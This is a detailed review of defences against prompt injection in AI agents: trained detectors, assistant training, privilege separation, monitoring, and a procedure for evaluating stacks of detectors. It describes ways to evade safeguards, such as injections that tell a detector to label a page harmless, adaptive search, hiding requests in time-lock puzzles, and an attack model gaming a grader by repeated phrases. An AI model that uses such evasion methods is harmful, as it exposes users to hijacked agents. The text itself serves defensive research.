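Adversarial training has been one of the most durable defenses for image classifiers, and researchers have begun to adapt it to injection detectors. *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained two small detectors for web agents. Each reads the user's request, the web page's text and a screenshot. The detectors learned first from about 177,000 examples, then from injections that also address the detector, for instance by telling it to label the page harmless.

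In the last stage, a language model tried up to five times to get each injection past the detector. It had access to the detector's reasoning and a memory of what had worked before. A second model discarded attempts that no longer carried out the attack. Cao and colleagues then trained the detector on the injections that had fooled it, and repeated the process for three rounds.

In tests on new websites, with ten attempts per case, the attacker got past the smaller detector in 5.6% of cases and the larger one in 3.1%. Without the adaptive stage, it got past the smaller detector in 28.8% of cases. The test used the same attack method and attacking model as the training, so the results may overestimate how well the detectors resist other attackers.

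A second test addressed this concern by using a different attacking model (GPT-5.1), a different search method, and tasks such as answering questions and summarising documents. Attacks succeeded about 3% of the time against both versions of WARD, compared with 46% against DataSentinel and 92% against PromptArmor and Prompt Guard. This is the best published result here for an injection detector facing an attacker it had not trained with.

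WARD's low false positive rate, about 0.25% of steps in ordinary web tasks, may not hold for those long documents. A detector that flagged most long documents, as DataSentinel did in earlier tests, would also let few attacks through. The attack was also short, with at most five rounds of rewriting. BrowseSafe-Guard looked much better after eight attempts than after 64, and Nasr and colleagues allowed 800. WARD's weights are public, so an attacker could practise on a private copy for much longer.

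### Training the assistant

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to the assistant in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. They argue that checking whether text resembles an attack, as detectors do, is the wrong test, because the attacker can reword the text but can't change what the user asked for. Their method, RETA, therefore trains the assistant to reason, before each action, about whether that action follows from the user's request.

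An attack model searches for injections that beat the untrained assistant. The assistant then trains on those injections, with rewards for ignoring the attacker's task, completing the user's task and reasoning correctly about the difference between the two. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B on AgentDojo. The adaptive column averages results across six attack methods on 40 tasks.

| Defence | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Ordinary tasks completed |
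|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% | 61.9% |
| Prompt Guard | 10.3% | 27.9% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| DataSentinel | 23.4% | 27.9% | 57.7% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% | 54.6% |
| Meta SecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% | 64.9% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% | 60.8% |

The two attack columns can't be compared directly, because the researchers chose the 40 adaptive tasks from those on which the untrained model was already vulnerable. Within the adaptive column, the two assistants trained to resist injections did much better than the assistants behind detectors. PIGuard almost eliminated the static attacks but made no difference to the adaptive ones.

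The strongest attack on RETA succeeded in three of the 40 tasks. With so few tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 20%. In some of the failures, the assistant correctly described an instruction as untrusted and then carried it out. It also made the opposite mistake, rejecting information from a document that it needed for the user's task. Under adaptive attack, the assistant completed 55.8% of users' tasks, compared with 69.2% for Meta SecAlign.

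### More attacks or more kinds of attack

Training of this kind depends on the attacks that developers collect. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (November 2026) reported that agents trained on a larger collection of injections were easier to hijack. The finding came from *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by the group that developed RETA.

The researchers used two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, to collect injections against Qwen3-4B. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then attacked both copies with three methods that neither copy had been trained against. The strongest method hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's injections in 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%) and the copy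 trained on RL-Hammer's in 11 (27.5%).

A difference of eight tasks could be due to chance, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups the group tried. The result compares two trained models, so it doesn't show that training on attacks is worse than no training. In an earlier pilot for RETA, training on RL-Hammer's injections did raise the success rate of one attack family from 25.7% to 30.7%, though it lowered the average across unseen static attacks from 33.3% to 19.6%.

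According to the group, an attacker rewarded only for success finds one trick that works and keeps rewording it. Training on thousands of successful injections may therefore teach the assistant to resist only a few tricks. Both automated attackers had mechanisms to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording. Zorz notes that RL-Hammer had satisfied its variety check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

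PIPETTE groups successful injections by strategy and gives the attacker an extra reward when an injection doesn't fit an existing group. After assistants were trained on the resulting collection, adaptive attacks succeeded against them 0% to 10% of the time, depending on the model. *AutoPI* (2026) describes a broader shift toward this approach, including a red-teaming system for Google's Gemini 4 that rewards new techniques.

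The same weakness could affect a whole stack. If a deployer trains several detectors on one automated attacker's output, they will probably all miss the kinds of attack it never tried. Training each detector on a different attacker's output might reduce this overlap, but none of these studies tested that.

### Less feedback for the attacker

Adaptive attackers learn from failed attempts, so a deployer can make those failures less informative. McKenzie and colleagues recommend concealing which component blocked a request, so every detector should trigger the same refusal. The refusals also need to take about the same time. If pattern rules block an input almost instantly and a language model judge takes 1.5 seconds, an attacker can tell from the delay which one responded.

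Even when all refusals look the same, an attacker who plants an injection can often see whether it worked, for example because the stolen data arrives. PISmith's attacker needed no other information. Identical refusals do hide partial progress from the attacker, which matters most when successes are so rare that the attacker has little else to learn from.

Keeping the detectors private prevents attackers from practising on exact copies. Sharma and colleagues left some details of their classifiers out of their paper for this reason. Secrecy helped MELON, but the automated search still beat it most of the time without information about how the defence worked. An attacker can also practise on a similar public detector, or try to train a copy from the system's answers. Privacy also makes it harder for outside researchers to check the detectors.

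A deployer could also choose detectors at random for each request. Running every detector under a veto rule blocks at least as much on any single attempt, so random choice is only worthwhile if it saves money or confuses the attacker. It can slow an attacker's search for text that gets past the detectors. An attacker would need nearly 400 tries of each text, by the usual statistical standards, to tell one that passes 60% of the time from one that passes 50% of the time.

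But the same randomness helps an attacker who needs only one success. Suppose the system picks one of three detectors at random each time, and a text evades two of them. The text has a 67% chance of passing on the first try and a 96% chance of passing at least once in three tries. If all three detectors ran every time, it would never pass. Attackers can also try to write text that evades every detector the system might pick, which is how Carlini and Wagner beat a randomised image detector.

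### Watching for repeated attempts

An attacker searching for a prompt that works usually fails many times before the first success, and a deployer can watch for those failures. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack on safety classifiers published in 2026, triggers many flags while it searches, so a system that monitors across requests may notice it.

How well this works depends on the false positive rate. BrowseSafe-Guard flagged 6.9% of clean pages, so a user who opens 100 clean pages would trigger about seven flags. An attacker needed only 17 attempts against it on average, and not all of those raised a flag, so the attacker would be hard to tell apart from an ordinary user. At WARD's rate of 0.25%, an ordinary user would trigger one flag in about 400 steps, so five flags in a short time would be very suspicious unless the user reads a lot about security, where false alarms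 tend to cluster.

Monitoring also helps more when the detectors are already strong. Cutting an attacker off after eight attempts would still have let BrowseSafe-Adapt succeed on 60% of tasks. In the LLMail-Inject contest, by contrast, the teams that beat the language model judge had failed an average of 506 times first. A limit of 50 attempts would probably have stopped many of them.

In prompt injection, the account that triggers a flag often belongs to the victim, who opened a malicious email or web page. If the system suspends accounts after a few flags, an attacker can lock people out by sending them obvious injections. Counting flags by sender or website avoids this, but attackers can use many addresses. They can also train an attack model on a private copy of a similar system, in which case the real deployer sees only the last few attempts. Once trained, PISmith's attacker often succeeded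 on new tasks at the first try.

### A limit on weak filters

Better training and monitoring may not be enough if the detectors are much weaker than the model they protect. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some language models, no filter that runs faster than the model can reliably tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

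Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool that hides a message so that anyone can recover it, but only after a set amount of computation that extra machines can't speed up. An attacker hides a harmful request inside such a puzzle. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and answer the request, but a filter with less time can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

For the purposes of the proof, a stack of filters counts as a single weak filter if together they use less computation than the puzzle requires. Adding more filters doesn't help, however different their designs are, until the stack as a whole has enough computation to solve the puzzle.

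The result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved, and that the model can and will decode the message and act on it. The theorem also proves only that such models exist, and it doesn't estimate how often attackers could use this method against commercial assistants. The attackers in the experiments above didn't need cryptography, since ordinary sentences got past most detectors.

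The proof covers filters that run outside the model. A deployer can respond with a more expensive judge that is as capable as the assistant, or with a probe that reads the assistant's activations after the assistant has decoded the text. The deployer can also check the output, but Ball and colleagues describe a setting where this is also computationally infeasible. They conclude that safety has to come partly from within the model.

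### Limits on what the assistant can do

All these detectors have to recognise an attack in text that the attacker wrote. Privilege separation avoids this by using two language models. A quarantined model reads the outside text but can't take actions, so the privileged model that chooses the actions never has to read it.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduces CaMeL, a detailed version of this design. Before the system opens any outside data, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program that determines which tools the system will use and in what order. As the program runs, separate software tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a security policy before every tool call. An injected email might change the content of a summary, but it can't add a step that sends the summary to someone else.

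CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with this guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended system. CaMeL has the most trouble when the right action depends on the outside text. For example, an assistant can't plan how to fix a bug before it has read the bug report.

Jacob and colleagues propose type-directed privilege separation, which relaxes the rule. The quarantined model may send information to the privileged one, but only as whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values or choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. None of these can contain a new instruction. A shopping assistant, for instance, receives two scores from 0 to 10 for each customer review, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance. A calendar assistant receives a list of time slots.

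Jacob and colleagues built three such assistants and compared them with ordinary versions.

| Assistant | Tasks completed, ordinary | Tasks completed, protected | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The researchers tested each assistant with one fixed injection, which would be weak evidence that a detector works. It matters less here because the protection comes from limiting what the quarantined model can send, and rewording an injection doesn't change those limits. The guarantee depends on the developer enforcing the restrictions properly. For example, Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists because a long enough list of numbers could spell out a message.

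An attacker can still supply false information. Fake reviews can raise a product's scores, but the shopping assistant uses the median, so the attacker would need to control about half of the reviews to move it far. A false bug report can send a coding assistant to the wrong part of the code. Outside text can also reach another system. The protected calendar assistant copies a meeting description into the calendar without reading it, and a different assistant that later opens the calendar would have no protection from that text.

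The loss in performance depends heavily on the task. There was none in shopping and scheduling, because a few numbers or time slots held all the information the assistant needed. The bug-fixing assistant received only the type of bug, the likely files and line numbers, and similar facts. It succeeded about a third less often, even though the researchers had worked hard to choose what to pass on. Each new kind of task needs its own design, and running at least two models adds expense.

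Detectors remain useful alongside these limits, particularly for tasks that need free text. It is hard to say how much usefulness a deployer gives up by choosing limits over a better-trained assistant. He, Wang and colleagues left CaMeL out of their comparison with RETA because existing benchmarks suit neither design well. In some tasks, the plan never depends on outside text, so an injection has nothing to redirect. Other tasks can't be completed by an assistant that can't act on outside text.

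## How should a stack of detectors be evaluated?

Many useful tasks still require an assistant to read free text and act on it, so deployers will keep stacking detectors and want to know how much a particular stack helps. Nasr and colleagues concluded from testing defences that small static tests mislead, automated attacks are useful but can't establish that a defence is robust, people still find attacks that automated methods miss, and models that grade attacks make mistakes. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend that evaluations of stacks say which attacker produced the figures, measure how closely two runs of the same attack agree when there is no defence, and attack the stack as assembled. This advice, together with mistakes from other experiments, suggests the following procedure.

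### Describe the attacker

The tester should start by writing down what the attacker knows, what the attacker learns from each failed attempt, how many attempts are allowed and what the attacker wants the assistant to do. An attack success rate of 10% means little without these details, because it could come from a stranger who sends one email or from someone with the detectors' weights and a week of computing time.

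It helps to test the stack against at least two attackers. One should match the likely threat, such as someone who opens an account with the same product and practises attacks there. The other should get everything the tester can provide, including the detectors' design, their scores and a large budget. If the stack withstands the stronger attacker, the deployer has less reason to worry about the weaker one. If it doesn't, the difference between the two results shows how much the stack depends on secrecy and limited access.

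The tester should also decide in advance which comparisons to make. Otherwise they may be tempted to drop an inconvenient attack, or to run many comparisons and report only the most striking one. Before the first run, Alotaibi and Ahmed recorded their hypotheses and the main pairs of defences they would compare, and they later listed where they had departed from the plan.

### Set the false positive rate on real traffic

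The tester should set the thresholds before any attack starts, so that the whole stack flags an acceptable share of harmless inputs. Every system in the comparison should have the same total false positive rate. Otherwise a stack may look stronger only because it flags more inputs of every kind, including harmless ones.

The harmless data has to come from the intended use. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the threshold of one of their probes to block about 1% of a collection of general instructions, but at that threshold the probe blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in their benchmark.

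Evaluators should set aside some of the harmless data to check the thresholds. If the stack flags 10 of 1,000 of these inputs, its actual false positive rate is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%, so a deployer who needs a much lower rate will need a much larger sample to confirm it. The check has to use the whole stack, because safeguards that alter text can together cause refusals that none causes alone.

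A false alarm rate per input can also understate the effect on users. If an agent reads 50 harmless pages to complete a task and the stack has an independent 1% chance of flagging each page, about 40% of tasks will trigger at least one false alarm. The tester should therefore also report how many ordinary tasks the agent completes with and without the stack.

### Count only complete attacks

An attack succeeds only if it passes every detector and the assistant then carries out the attacker's task. Counting evasion alone overstates the danger, because some texts that pass the detectors no longer work as injections.

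An evaluation can wrongly credit the detectors when the attack never reached the agent. The agent might never see a malicious page because it opened a different one. For the browser test in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic selected environments in which the model always encounters the injected text.

Testers also need to decide whether the user's task must succeed for an attack to count. In Nasr and colleagues' public competition, participants scored points only if the assistant completed both the user's task and the attacker's. For their automated search, completing the attacker's task was enough. Reporting results under both rules is useful because a user is more likely to notice an attack that ruins the original request.

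### Run the attack without detectors

Testing the model without any defence shows how much of the resistance comes from the model itself. With GPT-5 Mini as the assistant, the fixed attack template that Nasr and colleagues used had a 0% success rate against every defence they tested, and the rate was the same with no defence. A vendor that left out the undefended result could have credited its product with stopping every attack.

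Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest checking how often the attack succeeds on the undefended model, and how often that model answers harmless requests, before running a large experiment. If the attack almost never succeeds, or the model already refuses most harmless requests, the experiment can't show what the detectors add.

Testing the model without safeguards as a control can also reveal that the safeguards barely work. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment of a browser test. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Without the 8.0% figure, 7.6% might have looked like a respectable result for the older safeguards, which lowered the success rate by only 0.4 percentage points.

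An evaluation should ideally include two controls. Replaying the same texts without the detectors shows how many of the blocked ones would have worked. A fresh attack on the undefended system shows what the attacker could have achieved with no detectors to evade.

### Attack the assembled stack in several ways

The main attack should target the complete stack, with the detectors in their final order and at their final thresholds. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence isn't robust if any adaptive attack beats it, so the tester should report the strongest attack's result separately instead of averaging it with weaker ones.

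A reasonable evaluation uses at least three kinds of attack: a search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, an attack model trained by reinforcement learning, and attempts by people. These find different weaknesses. For example, Alotaibi and Ahmed's second attacker got past their guard model far more often than their first. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers which defences are present. They also advise researchers to make it easy for outsiders to attack the defence, and to spend time attacking it by hand themselves, because its designers may know its weaknesses best.

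The tester should also check that each attack can beat the undefended system and a detector known to be weak. If it can't, its failure against the stack is weak evidence that the stack is robust, because the attack itself may be flawed. For example, according to Nasr and colleagues, an automated search becomes close to random guessing if its score records only success or failure.

In a transfer test, the attacker prepares texts using surrogates and submits them without seeing any results from the stack. The surrogates should include several base models and at least one detector that resembles a member of the stack, since relying on one badly chosen surrogate can make a vulnerable system look safe. The tester should report the result for each surrogate, because an attacker may know which one works best.

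### Report success against attempts and cost

A single success rate doesn't show how many attempts the attacker made. In VentureBeat's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, but the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

Testers can't calculate an attack's success rate after many attempts from its success rate after one. If each attempt on the graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly have succeeded within 200 attempts. The actual rate was lower, probably because some scenarios were much harder than others. Testers should therefore run the full number of attempts and plot the share of all attack goals, including those never reached, that had been reached after,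 for example, 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

The resources used per attempt matter too. Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing human and automated attacks by number of attempts alone, since a program may make orders of magnitude more attempts than a person and still finish sooner or find more attacks. A useful report gives the number of queries, model fees, computing time and hours of human work. It also lists the resources needed to prepare an attack separately from those needed to use it, because an attack model may need thousands of queries for training but very few against each new victim.

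### Repeat the attack and check the grader

Automated attacks involve chance, so one failed run is weak evidence that the stack resists attack. Nasr and colleagues saw large differences between runs of their search and expect several independent runs per scenario to succeed more often than one.

Each run needs its own random seed. In an earlier version of their study, Alotaibi and Ahmed let searches against different defences share a stream of random numbers. If two defences had no effect on the search, both searches made the same choices, and the defences appeared to fail together. Even with settings meant to make the model's output repeatable, 6.3% of its replies changed when the researchers reran the same prompts in different batches.

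The grader, which decides whether an attack succeeded, can be wrong. Nasr and colleagues trained an attack model that, when attacking a defence called StruQ, learned to repeat a phrase many times. The target tended to echo the phrase, which earned a high score but showed little about the defence. The researchers checked all their attacks by hand to make sure none of them exploited errors like this.

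When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent their grader the same question repeatedly, 4.7% of the pairs of answers differed on whether the attack had worked. They had it judge each reply five times and took the majority verdict. If they had counted the grader's refusals to judge as failed attacks, they would have underestimated attack success by seven to nine percentage points for most of the defences.

Prompt injection is often easier to grade than jailbreaking, because a program can check whether the assistant sent the email or deleted the file. But in the competition on AgentDojo, the automatic check was sometimes wrong, and human judges had to rule on appeals.

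### Remove each detector in turn

To find out what a detector adds, the tester removes it and attacks the remaining stack:

value of detector i = success without detector i − success against the full stack

If attackers succeed 30% of the time against the full stack and 42% of the time when one detector is removed, that detector lowers their success rate by 12 percentage points.

When a tester removes a detector to measure its contribution, the remaining detectors need new thresholds that restore the stack's original total false positive rate. Removing a detector also removes its false alarms, so the others can be more sensitive. If they stay at their old thresholds, the tester will overestimate what the missing detector contributed.

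Testing a stack with one detector removed also requires a new attack. Replaying old attempts shows how many texts only that detector had blocked, but an attacker who no longer faces it could write different ones, so the replay may underestimate the detector's value.

Two nearly identical detectors can each appear worthless when removed alone, because the other catches most of the same attacks. Removing both might make the stack much weaker, so the tester should also remove groups of similar detectors together, such as all the judges built on one vendor's models.

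Testing a seven-member stack this way takes eight separate attacks, before any repeats. An easier first step is to give every detector the same set of adaptive attack texts and see which detectors block any that would otherwise have succeeded. This won't establish how useful each detector is, but it shows where to focus further testing.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester has two detectors, A and B, and 200 attack goals for an email assistant. The tester sets the thresholds so that A alone, B alone and the two together under the veto rule each flag 1% of harmless emails. The transfer attack submits one prepared text per goal. The adaptive attacker knows the design and gets up to 100 attempts per goal.

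| System | Harmless emails flagged | Static attack success | Transfer attack success | Adaptive success, 10 attempts | Adaptive success, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0% | 40% | 45% | 80% | 95% |
| A alone | 1% | 8% | 20% | 45% | 80% |
| B alone | 1% | 12% | 15% | 35% | 70% |
| A and B | 1% | 4% | 9% | 24% | 62% |

An evaluation should first measure how often attacks succeed without a detector. Only 40% of the static attacks do, and 4% succeed against the stack, so the stack stops nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise work. After 100 adaptive attempts, it stops only about a third of the attacks that would otherwise work.

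B is better than A in every column except the static one. A deployer who looked only at that column and could afford only one detector would buy A. Much of A's advantage disappears in the transfer test, perhaps because one of the surrogates closely resembles A.

With only two detectors, the single-detector rows also show how much each one adds to the stack. After 100 attempts, removing A raises attack success from 62% to 70% and removing B raises it to 80%, so A contributes eight percentage points and B contributes 18. Adding A to B also slows the attacker, who reaches 35% success against B alone in ten attempts but needs about 20 against the stack, assuming success rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of attempts. Whether that delay justifies a second detector depends on what it costs to run and how likely the deployer is to catch an attacker between the tenth and 20th attempts.

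Eight points is a difference of 16 goals, and the table doesn't show whether it could be due to chance. To judge that, the tester has to compare outcomes goal by goal. Suppose 22 goals succeeded only against B alone and six only against the stack. Chance would produce a split that uneven less than one time in 200. If the numbers were 60 and 44, the difference would still be 16, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in seven. Running the attack again would help show which case is closer to the truth.

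### What developers report

Some developers now publish tests that follow parts of this procedure. For its September 2026 system card, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios against newer ones. Anthropic ran the test with and without its prompt injection probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. It also reported results for a stronger version of Shade trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

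The table covers three models with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it answers.

| Model | Version of Shade | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios beaten, no probes | Scenarios beaten, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Older | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | Stronger | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
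| Opus 5 | Older | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | Stronger | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | Older | 0.30% | 0.09% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | Stronger | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

Against the stronger attacker, the probes stopped four fifths of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded on Opus 5, but Shade still succeeded in every scenario within 200 attempts. The lower success rate per attempt helps a deployer if attackers get only a few tries, but very little if they can keep trying.

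The ranking of the models also changed with the attacker. Opus 5 was more robust than Fable 5.1 against the older version of Shade but less robust against the stronger one. The probes helped Sonnet 5 much less than they helped the other two models against the stronger version, so the benefit measured on one model may not apply to another.

Fable 5.1 was also protected by a classifier that can send requests it flags as possible hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker and no probes, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, including all the successful attacks. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This doesn't prove that switching models caused the failures, because the classifier may have sent the most dangerous attacks to Opus 4.8. But a test of Fable 5.1 and its probes without the classifier would have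 missed the route that all the successful attacks took. The guarantee that an extra veto can't let new attacks through doesn't apply to a detector that sends requests to another model, because it changes which model answers them.

Anthropic's figures also show why it is useful to check for chance and for faulty settings. When Sonnet 5 ran without extended thinking, the older attacker succeeded in 0.20% of attempts with the probes and 0.15% without them. That is about 16 successes instead of 12 in 8,000 attempts, a difference that chance could easily produce. Gray Swan also found that in earlier system cards, runs of Claude 5 models labelled as having no extended thinking had used it, because the default setting had changed.

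The browser test was closer to a transfer test because Anthropic used attacks developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. It allowed ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios. The attacks succeeded 2.64% of the time against Fable 5.1 without safeguards and never with "auto mode", which combines the probes with a classifier that checks the agent's actions before they happen. Anthropic argues that an attacker would have to defeat both layers independently. The published comparison doesn't report results for either layer alone, so it doesn't show what each contributes. Attacks developed against Opus 4.7 are also a weaker test than attacks aimed at auto mode.

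Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have helped Gray Swan and several model developers build a shared benchmark. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked on several models. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after 15. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards specific to prompt injection, so these figures reflect the model's own resistance more than that of a stack of detectors.

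Results on a fixed benchmark can also become outdated quickly. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attacks on Opus 5 had failed in all 129 browser scenarios and succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. The Gray Swan figure rose to 4.8% in the September card, which used an updated version of the benchmark with new scenarios and attacks. The stronger version of Shade succeeded against the same model in all 40 coding scenarios. This doesn't contradict the browser result, since coding and browsing are different tasks, but it is a good reason not to conclude from the browser result that prompt injection is solved.

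### Are unlimited attackers realistic?

Anthropic calls the Shade test "deliberately permissive". Real attackers usually don't know exactly which system they face, and repeated attempts make it more likely that someone will notice them. A deployer could reasonably object that a stack doesn't need to stop an attacker who has practised on the test scenarios.

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a large budget. They accept that a defence can rely on the amount of computation needed to break it, as cryptography does, but they distinguish an attack that no existing computer could carry out from one that a cluster of graphics processors could complete in a day.

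That is the right standard for a claim that a stack is secure, but it is less useful to a deployer choosing between two stacks that would both eventually fail. A test with a limited budget can support a narrower claim for that purpose, such as "these attackers, with this feedback, reached at most 5% of their goals within 50 attempts". If the deployer blocks an account after 50 suspicious attempts, that figure may be a fair estimate of the risk, provided attackers can't open new accounts or practise somewhere else.

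The budget should allow for attackers who spread their attempts across many victims. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If 0.39% of those attempts succeeded, as in the test of Opus 5 with probes against the older version of Shade, about four users would be affected on average, each after seeing no more than one suspicious message.

Static tests are still useful for some purposes. A deployer can easily run them after every update, and they quickly show when a change has broken something. If a detector misses many published attacks that work on the assistant, the deployer can reject it without running an adaptive test, but a detector that passes still needs one. Static tests also estimate protection against people who copy attacks from the internet, and Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors have practical value against unsophisticated attackers.

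Passing the adaptive test doesn't prove security either. Nasr and colleagues say that an experiment can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Alotaibi and Ahmed's attacker never beat the full stack on Llama-2 in 300 attempts. They reported that it had found no successful attack within its budget, and didn't call the risk zero. If the attempts were independent, that attacker's true success rate could still be as high as 1%. But the attempts covered the same 100 requests three times, so the uncertainty is larger.

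More attempts reduce this kind of uncertainty, but they don't show how often a better attacker would succeed. The older version of Shade made 8,000 attempts on Opus 5 with probes, enough to measure its 0.39% success rate quite precisely, but the stronger version succeeded 47 times as often.
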